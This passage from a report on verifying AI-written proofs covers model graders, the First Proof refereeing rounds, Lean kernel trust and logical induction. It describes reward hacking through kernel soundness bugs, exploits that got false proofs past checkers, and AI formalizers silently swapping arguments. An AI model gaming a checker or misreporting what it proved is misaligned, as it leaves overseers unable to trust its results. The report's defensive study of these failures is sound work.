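On 200 AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps over eight attempts, both with and without this rewriting. The team also tested both methods on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. Each method missed roughly 40% of these errors after eight attempts. Both also reported several other faults per paper, some of which may be real errors that the authors never announced.

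False positive rates vary widely between graders. Gupta and Joshi list a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They also report tests in which the "response" was just a symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of these responses, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%.

A grader's false positive rate can also rise as the proof writer improves. One grader that worked without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong responses from a weak model but 83% of those from a stronger one. This is a particular danger in training, where the writer keeps getting better.

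### Ten research problems and thirty referees

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that arose in research and whose solutions are still unpublished. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the June 2026 round, which tested four systems on ten problems. The human proofs were at most eight pages long. The organizers ran every system themselves, for up to 24 hours and without human help.

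Thirty experts met for two days to review the 39 solutions, which were labeled with animal names instead of the systems' names. Two or three referees read each solution and recommended one of four verdicts: "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" or "reject". The editors then made a single decision on each solution, and the first two verdicts counted as passes.

A flawed proof passed if it needed only minor revisions. Referees unsure whether a revision was minor had to ask whether they trusted a mathematician in the field to repair the gap so completely that nobody would need to review the repair. A correct proof could not fail for bad writing or missing citations.

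| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil did best, with six passes. It produced nothing on problem 6 because of a technical failure. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would probably have solved that problem, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it is built on, did. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven" and attributes the uncertainty to answers near the pass mark.

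One referee considered ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions to the wording. On problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a claim that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and agreed that finding one would take substantial work. Neither disagreement affected whether the solution passed.

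Problem 3 shows how much judgment it can take to decide that a proof passes. The problem asks for which probabilities p an inequality holds, and the mathematicians who set it had only a partial answer. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for some values and disproved it for others, but missed a known result that would have settled all values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

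The errors were often hard to spot. Solutions tended to explain routine steps in detail and skim over the hardest one. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, but the cited paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, an error a non-expert would have trouble noticing. A grader that rewards fluent writing would probably miss such errors.

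Barkallah and colleagues turned the referee reports into a test for model graders. They kept 16 solutions on which the referees agreed. Thirteen of these were flawed, with 24 distinct errors in total. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read each proof whole and 66% when it checked the proof in blocks. About three quarters of the errors it reported matched ones the referees had found. These figures are rough because the test had only 16 proofs, and leaving out the solutions on which the referees disagreed probably made it easier.

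The systems have since improved. In the third round, in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). This time wrong solutions could receive negative scores, while blank ones scored zero. Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three problems and left five blank. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds because the problems and the scoring changed. Referees also began scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

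### What a passing grade is worth

Anyone with the right knowledge can check a reported fault by looking at the passage, but a report of no faults identifies no passage to check. The verdicts on programs discussed earlier have the same asymmetry. In DeepSeek's automatic labeling, the meta-verifier checks only reports of faults, which are the easier kind to check.

Repeated grading helps only if the attempts fail on different proofs. If a grader missed a flaw half the time and its attempts were independent, the chance of 64 misses in a row would be negligible. But a given model may miss some flaws on every attempt. On the First Proof solutions, running GPT-5.5 several times on whole proofs found almost no errors that the first run had missed. Checking the blocks repeatedly raised the share of errors found only from 66% to 71%. Using different models may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi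 cite a result that nine leading models, used together as judges, were worth only about two independent votes.

The chance that an accepted proof is correct also depends on how many of the graded proofs are correct. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones. If half of the proofs it grades are correct, 75% of those it accepts are correct. If the problems are so hard that only one proof in ten is correct, the figure falls to 25%.

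A trained grader can recognize a valid step that a rule checker would reject because its list of rules doesn't cover it. But the grader's standard comes from whoever scored the training proofs, and standards differ. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses one grading policy for olympiad solutions and another for First Proof's research problems. Under the olympiad policy, omitting a nontrivial argument that the result needs is a substantial fault. Under the research policy, the same gap is minor if the proof states the missing claim and gives a coherent route to it, unless the grader has found a reason why that route fails.

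DeepSeek's scoring instructions are even stricter about citations. A proof that relies on a published theorem without proving it cannot receive a 1, even if the theorem is true and the citation is accurate. Research mathematicians routinely cite theorems this way, and First Proof's referees accepted it. DeepSeek's grader could therefore mark down a valid research proof even when it follows its instructions correctly.

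## Proofs checked by a proof assistant

A proof assistant accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel can check every step, which leaves no gaps for referees to disagree about. AI developers mostly use the proof assistant Lean. In 2026 their systems used it to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that can run to millions of lines. The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, and people still have to make sure that this statement is the one they want proved.

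### A three-line proof

This Lean proof concludes that Alex has access because all managers have access and Alex is a manager:

```
theorem alex_access (P : Type) (Manager Access : P → Prop) (alex : P)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Manager x → Access x) (h2 : Manager alex) : Access alex :=
  h1 alex h2
```

The first line introduces a collection of people P, two properties that people can have, and one person, alex. The second line gives the premises, labeled h1 and h2, and then the conclusion. These two lines are the statement. The third line is the proof, which Lean users call a proof term.

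Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of 3 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel works out the type of the proof term piece by piece:

| Expression | Type |
|---|---|
| h1 | for every x, if x is a manager, x has access |
| h1 alex | if alex is a manager, alex has access |
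| h1 alex h2 | alex has access |

The last type matches the conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof. The second row applies universal instantiation and the third applies modus ponens. If h2 were instead "Alex is not a manager" and the conclusion were "Alex lacks access", the kernel would reject the term, because the function "h1 alex" needs a proof that Alex is a manager.

Most people write longer proofs using commands called tactics instead, such as one that simplifies an equation. Parts of Lean outside the kernel turn these tactics into a proof term. Bugs in those parts should not matter, nor should it matter if a model found the tactics by trial and error, because the kernel checks the finished term. A proof term is therefore a certificate, like the integers that prove that a number is a greatest common divisor.

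Once the kernel has accepted the three lines, a reader still has to trust the kernel's code, the compiler, the computer, and the consistency of Lean's logic. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, exactly when standard set theory plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals is consistent. These cardinals are infinite sizes that standard set theory cannot prove to exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show the stronger result that the two systems prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, a language for whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone also has to confirm that "all managers have access" is the building's actual policy.

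This proof uses no axioms, statements Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard ones. "propext" makes statements equal if each implies the other, "Quot.sound" lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, and "Classical.choice" picks an element from any collection that has one. Lean derives the law of the excluded middle from these three.

### Training AlphaProof on the kernel's verdict

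Strict checking by a proof assistant is valuable for reinforcement learning because a model can't earn a reward with a lucky guess or fluent writing. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, with Lean as the checker, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

The team needed many formal problems, so it used a version of the Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. A single translation attempt succeeded about 60% of the time, but mistranslations do little harm in training. If "positive integer" becomes "integer", the new statement may be easier, harder or false, but the kernel can still correctly check whether a proof establishes it. AlphaProof can also try to disprove a statement, so even a false one can produce a reward.

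AlphaProof is modeled on AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The "position" is the list of goals left to prove, and a "move" is a tactic. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how hard the remaining goals are, and a search explores the most promising ones. Lean carries out each tactic and returns either the new goals or an error. When no goals remain and Lean accepts the proof, the network learns from it.

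For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants of it, trains on them, and then returns to the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

Google DeepMind (2024) tested AlphaProof on that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest in the competition, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total.

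According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company's prover solved eight of the 12 Putnam problems in Lean by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days. One proof took 110 minutes and is 652 lines long. Anthropic has since formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines.

### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity v and pressure p change, given its viscosity ν and an outside force f:

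∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v = νΔv − ∇p + f, with ∇·v = 0

The second equation means the fluid doesn't compress. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize for settling whether smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. It accepts a proof of any one of four statements, and Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* expresses all four in Lean.

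| | Space | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | unbounded | With no outside force, every permitted starting velocity leads to a flow that stays smooth forever. |
| B | repeating | the same as A |
| C | unbounded | For some permitted starting velocity and some smooth force, no flow stays smooth forever. |
| D | repeating | the same as C |

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a written proof and a Lean formalization in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Both prove statements C and D of the official prize problem, the two versions in which smooth solutions can break down. As The Rundown AI describes it, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acting on a limited region for a limited time drives its speed to infinity while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. Formalizing the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

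Without the force, this fluid would stay at rest, so the example leaves open whether a fluid can blow up on its own, which is the question in A and B. The day before OpenAI's announcement, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (Tao, 2026) discussed blowup results by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster for related equations, also with a force. Tao wrote that mathematicians expected blowup for Navier–Stokes with a force, and probably even without one.

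In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup without a force for the Navier-Stokes equations, with heavy use of AI and a Lean formalization. They built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies close to it, as Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blowup without a force for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

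The November result is logically stronger than the September one. Zero counts as a smooth force, so blowup without a force, from a starting velocity that meets the prize's conditions, implies C and also refutes A. Blowup with a force doesn't imply blowup without one, and it doesn't refute A. The description "Navier–Stokes blowup, checked in Lean" fits both results, so readers can tell them apart only by their formal statements.

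A small change to the statement can even remove all the difficulty. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements, lists the Navier–Stokes alternatives separately and deliberately doesn't join them with "or". For a fixed viscosity, "A or C" has a short proof. Either A is true, or some starting velocity has no smooth flow without a force, in which case C is true with a force of zero. The kernel would accept this proof, although it doesn't show which alternative holds.

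### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean can check only whether the proof is valid.

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a mistaken attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any attempted proof. Someone who tries to prove a theorem is therefore likely to discover a mistake that makes it false.

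Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, planted one in Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers gives 0 when the true result would be negative. The false version in effect requires only that the sum of two primes minus n be 0, rather than that the primes add up to n. The primes 3 and 3 then work for n = 20, since Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0.

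All six kernels in an online checking service accepted the proof, which used no extra axioms. Karazoupis compared the pair 3 and 3 with 999,998 even numbers, and its sum matched only one of them, 6. The kernels' results were still correct, because the proof does establish the statement they received.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. According to Xena Project, about 38 of these formalizations do not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

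### Definitions behind the statement

A short statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Axiom Math has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, with about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code defining the terms in its statement. The Xena Project knows of nobody who has carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the classification's exceptional cases.

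The post argues that the best evidence that these definitions are correct is that the theorem has a proof. If someone had defined a sporadic group incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. The proof is good evidence against random slips, but weaker evidence against an error that makes the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple group" that leaves out some simple groups.

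Definitions can also fail in unusual cases. Lean requires a function to return a value even where the mathematics leaves it undefined, so libraries fill in a "junk value". In Google DeepMind's formalization of Navier–Stokes, the divergence ∇·v is 0 wherever the velocity is not differentiable, so a non-differentiable velocity field could be wrongly counted as incompressible. The formalization rules this out by separately requiring the velocity to be smooth.

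The original wording of a problem can also need correction. The Clay Mathematics Institute later added an erratum to its Navier–Stokes problem, requiring the pressure as well as the velocity to be periodic in the periodic case. Google DeepMind's version includes this correction.

Someone can mislead readers by changing the meaning of a familiar symbol. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) redefined "+" as multiplication and then proved "1 + 0 = 0". The proof passed the standard tools, and Lean still displayed the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0".

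A program called comparator guards against such tricks. It reads the intended statement from a separate, trusted file and checks that the submitted proof proves that same statement. The manual recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, including all AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Comparator can't help if the trusted file is wrong, as in the Goldbach example.

### Extra axioms

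In Lean, an author can make any theorem easy to prove by adding it as an axiom, or can use the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A built-in command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one behind "sorry", so readers can find both shortcuts. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* counts a proof as a solution only if it avoids "sorry" and uses just the three standard axioms. Comparator enforces a similar list of permitted axioms.

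The list of axioms a proof depends on can change even when the proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check of the 26 Lean files behind a website's claims. Six kernels accepted all the files, but under the newest version of Lean, two no longer compiled and eight theorems depended on `Classical.choice`, an axiom the site had not listed. Lean's own library had changed its proof of a basic fact about numbers. `Classical.choice` is standard, so the change hardly matters to most mathematicians, but it would matter to someone who wanted a proof without that axiom.

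The check also found 13 statements on the site that overstated what the files proved. The kernels could not have detected this, because the website's text was not part of their input.

### A formal proof that differs from the published one

A Lean proof of a paper's main theorem does not necessarily verify the paper's own argument, though readers may assume it does, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean usually keeps revising its code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel accepts any valid proof of the theorem, so the system can repair or replace the original argument without any notice to the reader.

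In a simple example, ChatGPT was asked to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof, even though the argument the user wanted to check is wrong.

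They then compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version. One lemma concerns N, a derivative in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹, the operation that undoes it. If ‖G‖ᵣ is the largest size that a function G and its derivatives up to order r can reach, the two versions are

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where Cₘ and Kₘ are constants. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of five extra derivatives of F instead of four. The proofs also differ. Both add up a series over all frequencies, but the terms shrink like the third power of the frequency in the paper and like the fourth power in Lean, which uses up another derivative.

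In a second example, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using only the size of a velocity difference near a given region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues report that neither bound can easily replace the other.

They do not claim the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper or reuse parts of it. A mathematician who cites the four-derivative bound, for example, has to check the paper's proof of it, because Lean verified only the five-derivative one. Two mismatches in a long paper don't show how common such mismatches are.

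Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. The result covers every possible text, so it doesn't show that a particular paper is hard to translate faithfully. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches in these two passages, it found each one in a little over three minutes, but confirming them by hand took much longer.

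### Kernel bugs in 2026

All this assumes that the kernel works. A soundness bug lets it accept an invalid proof. In the worst case, it accepts a proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. A model that found such a bug during training could earn a reward on every problem.

Such bugs used to be rare. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the release history of Lean 3, the previous version. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and several soundness bugs turned up within weeks.

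The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a vulnerability that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect Comparator.

The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of certain complicated definitions, and Kumar's proof contained an invalid expression in that unchecked part. According to *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release that fixed the bug, the exploit also worked against comparator.

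Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda inspected the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug that made it accept the invalid expression. That bug had been fixed about a week earlier. To pass both checkers, the proof had to exploit both bugs. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after they received the report.

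In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) used the episode to question Lean's design. Lean stores whole proof terms, partly so that other programs can recheck them, and its kernel handles complicated definitions directly. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and compared proof terms to a spare car that you tow everywhere but that fails when you need it. Other systems, including Isabelle, can discard each proof once their kernel has checked it.

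Two days later, however, De Moura, who created Lean, gave some evidence that a second checker can help. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system that specializes in security to search for more errors in the kernel, and nanoda caught all the errors the system found, although Selsam was looking for bugs rather than trying to pass off a false theorem as true. But in August, the Lean Language Reference reported another soundness bug, and nanoda also accepted the false proof that used it.

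Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in how Lean extracts pieces of text to make a very short "proof" of the theorem appear with the blue marks that normally indicate success.

### Checkers with their own proofs

The Lean developers responded by making it easier to recheck proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces a command that can check a proof with the official kernel, a hardened copy of it, and four other checkers.

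One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. The proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and a later section explains why a system can't fully establish its own soundness. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so con-leche is not entirely independent of that kernel.

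Errors could also remain in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust, and a proof links the Rust version to the original. The same compiler error is unlikely to affect both versions.

In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner counts 36 Lean checkers in a public collection. He has not yet seen an AI system try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, which is reassuring but reflects only the cases he knows of.

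Large proofs are becoming harder to check. The Xena Project's author ran out of memory when trying to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another Lean project has more than 50 million lines. According to de Moura, the current way of using outside checkers does not scale to projects of this size.

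### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Mathematicians disagree about whether a checker's verdict is enough for them to know that a result is true, even if the checker works perfectly. In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, Friedman (2026) says he believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say he knows that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and become convinced.

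Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every claim. Lean automates the skeptic's role. Friedman thinks this cannot replace human skepticism, because mathematicians develop their understanding by trying to refute a claim. His example, from the mathematician David Bessis, is that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third point soon sees why there can't be one. A certificate would confirm the claim without showing why it is true.

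*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) starts from David Hilbert's definition of a proof, in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by modus ponens. Mathematicians adopted this as the official standard, which let them describe their subject as completely objective. Nesterov calls that "a convenient lie" because he knows of no one who has ever submitted a paper written this way. Papers leave out steps that their readers can fill in.

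He compares this with software. People accept a neural network that can beat a grandmaster at chess as a working program, even though nobody can find the chess insight in its numbers. A huge Lean proof raises the question of whether mathematicians should be equally accepting, since it meets Hilbert's standard but may not help anyone understand the theorem.

The Xena Project's post, published the day before Friedman's essay, describes Lean code as an important signal, provided that someone has compared the statement with the paper, compiled the code and run the other tests. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet done so. The post rejects both the view that a paper with Lean code must be correct and the view that kernel bugs and reward hacking make the code nearly worthless. It also reports that OpenAI's authors withdrew three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and that none of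 the three had Lean code. Human readers also make mistakes, and a kernel reliably catches a sign error in a formal proof.

Someone who only hears that Lean accepted a proof is appealing to authority, because they are relying on other people's word. Someone who reads the formal statement and its definitions, then runs several checkers, has much better grounds for believing the theorem but still doesn't learn why it is true. Few people can do this for a proof of 13 million lines.

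The clearest case so far is Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026, an internal AI model generated the proof, which exists only as an enormous body of Lean code. Breitner writes that mathematicians turned to con-leche when they rushed to check it. Tao expects that working out the proof's strategy will take some time.

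## Judging beliefs by consistency instead of by steps

Mathematicians often have views on how likely a conjecture is to be true before anyone has proved or refuted it. A proof assistant cannot grade such views, because there is no proof to check, but one can still test whether they are consistent with each other. This test doesn't require the reasoner to follow particular rules of inference, and it can find a mistake even when nobody knows which statements are true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a standard for reasoning about unproved mathematical claims. Other researchers use simpler consistency tests on chess engines and language models.

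### A bet that cannot lose

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.7 to "A and B". "A and B" entails A, so it can't be more likely than A. We can measure the mistake by treating each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Someone can then buy a ticket on A from the system for $0.60 and sell the system a ticket on "A and B" for $0.70, keeping the $0.10 difference.

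| Outcome | Received for A | Paid out on "A and B" | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both true | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| A is true, B is false | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| A is false | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

The bettor gains at least $0.10 whatever happens, without knowing anything about A or B. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and call probabilities coherent if they fit some probability distribution. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

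Some philosophers doubt that the betting argument explains why incoherent beliefs are irrational. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that it ties beliefs to preferences, which may have nothing to do with knowledge. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) discusses almost the same example and also rejects the argument. But probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for "A and B" would be inconsistent even if nobody placed a bet, because "A and B" entails A. Bets are still useful for finding and measuring inconsistency.

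### Uncertainty about mathematics

Ordinary probability theory sets too high a standard for reasoning about mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies this, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't had time to compute the digit should give a 7 a probability of about 10%.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement. A reasoner with limited time may be open to some Dutch books, but no efficient program should be able to keep profiting from the reasoner's mistakes forever.

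"Logical Induction" describes the reasoner as a market that sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language each day. A separate "deductive process" outputs more and more theorems. For example, by day n it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. Traders are programs that place orders based on the prices so far. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

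Since many sentences are still undecided on a given day, the framework values a trader's shares in every "plausible world". A world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is plausible on day n if it makes all the theorems published so far true. Let V(n, W) be the trader's cash after day n plus the value of its shares in world W. The trader exploits the market if, over all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n,

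V(n, W) has a lower bound but no upper bound.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the theorem appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day can have lost at most $4.50 before then. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A market that kept the prices of 0.6 and 0.7 from the first example would fail even sooner, because the logical rule for "and" holds in every world.

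Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody can prove. Suppose φ and ψ are unprovable, but "φ or ψ" is a theorem. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5, and once the theorem is proved, they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, prices in a market that paid out only on proof would estimate whether each sentence is provable.

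### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues call markets that meet the criterion logical inductors, and they prove many properties of them. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market without the property being proved.

- **Convergence:** the price of each sentence settles down to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time while never holding more than one share.
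- **Coherence in the limit:** the limiting prices form a coherent set of probabilities. Theorems go to 1 and refutable sentences to 0. Sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted end up strictly between the two.
- **Learning ahead of proof:** if an efficient program can list theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

A slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, illustrates the third property. For each input n, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, and running the program proves it, but this may take far longer than n days. If the market kept underpricing such sentences, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect the profit and repeat. So from some day on, the market gives each new sentence a probability near 1 long before it is proved.

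The market also learns relationships between sentences it can't yet decide. If a program must output 0, 1 or 2, the market's probabilities for the three outputs eventually add up to about 1, even while nobody knows which output is correct. If no efficient method can predict certain distant digits of π, the market eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to each of those digits being a 7.

### How to build such a market

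The construction starts from a list of all efficiently computable traders. It gives each trader a range of budgets and scales down the trader's orders whenever they could lose more than the budget. It then merges all these versions into one trader, in which the k-th trader with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b). These weights limit the merged trader's possible losses.

On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the merged trader's orders would earn at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Such prices exist because the framework requires orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys a sentence at a low price and sells it at a high one must therefore do neither at some price in between.

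The merged trader can therefore never gain more than $1 in total (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …). If any single trader could exploit the market, the merged trader would too, because it contains a fixed fraction of that trader and the rest can lose only a limited amount. Since the merged trader's gains are capped, no single trader can exploit the market.

### Why the guarantees say little about any given day

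Garrabrant and colleagues state that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". Their algorithm finds each day's prices by trying possible sets of prices one by one, while the number of traders keeps growing. It also cannot focus on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

The main limitation is that nobody can compute how long to wait for an accurate price, and a faster computer would not change this. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any level below 1, a day after which the sentence's price must be above that level if it is a theorem. One could then search for a proof of the sentence while also looking for a day on which its price was too low for a theorem. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem stays below some level short of 1. The searches would therefore decide whether any sentence of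 arithmetic is a theorem, which no program can do, so the waiting times can't be computed.

A market can also meet the criterion despite any finite stretch of bad prices. It could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for a million days and still be a logical inductor if its later prices were good enough. So no finite record of an AI system's answers can establish whether the system meets the criterion.

Later work has remained theoretical. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to decisions, such as whether to accept bets on remote digits of π. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as a way for one program to estimate whether another will cooperate before it can prove the answer.

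### Who supplies the logic

The criterion comes close to certifying reasoning without appeal to rules given to the reasoner, since the market may set its prices by any method. Rules still matter because the deductive process uses them to derive the theorems it publishes. The algorithm develops beliefs about arithmetic if the process proves theorems of arithmetic, and about sets if the process is based on set theory. If the process used an unsound rule, such as denying the antecedent, traders would profit by betting on the resulting falsehoods, and the prices of those falsehoods would rise.

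The scoring also assumes the law of the excluded middle, because each world makes either a sentence or its negation true. If the process published a contradiction, no plausible worlds would remain, so no trader could exploit the market and any prices would meet the criterion from then on. A program that tests only for unsatisfiability has a similar problem when its premises contradict each other.

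### Testing systems stronger than their judges

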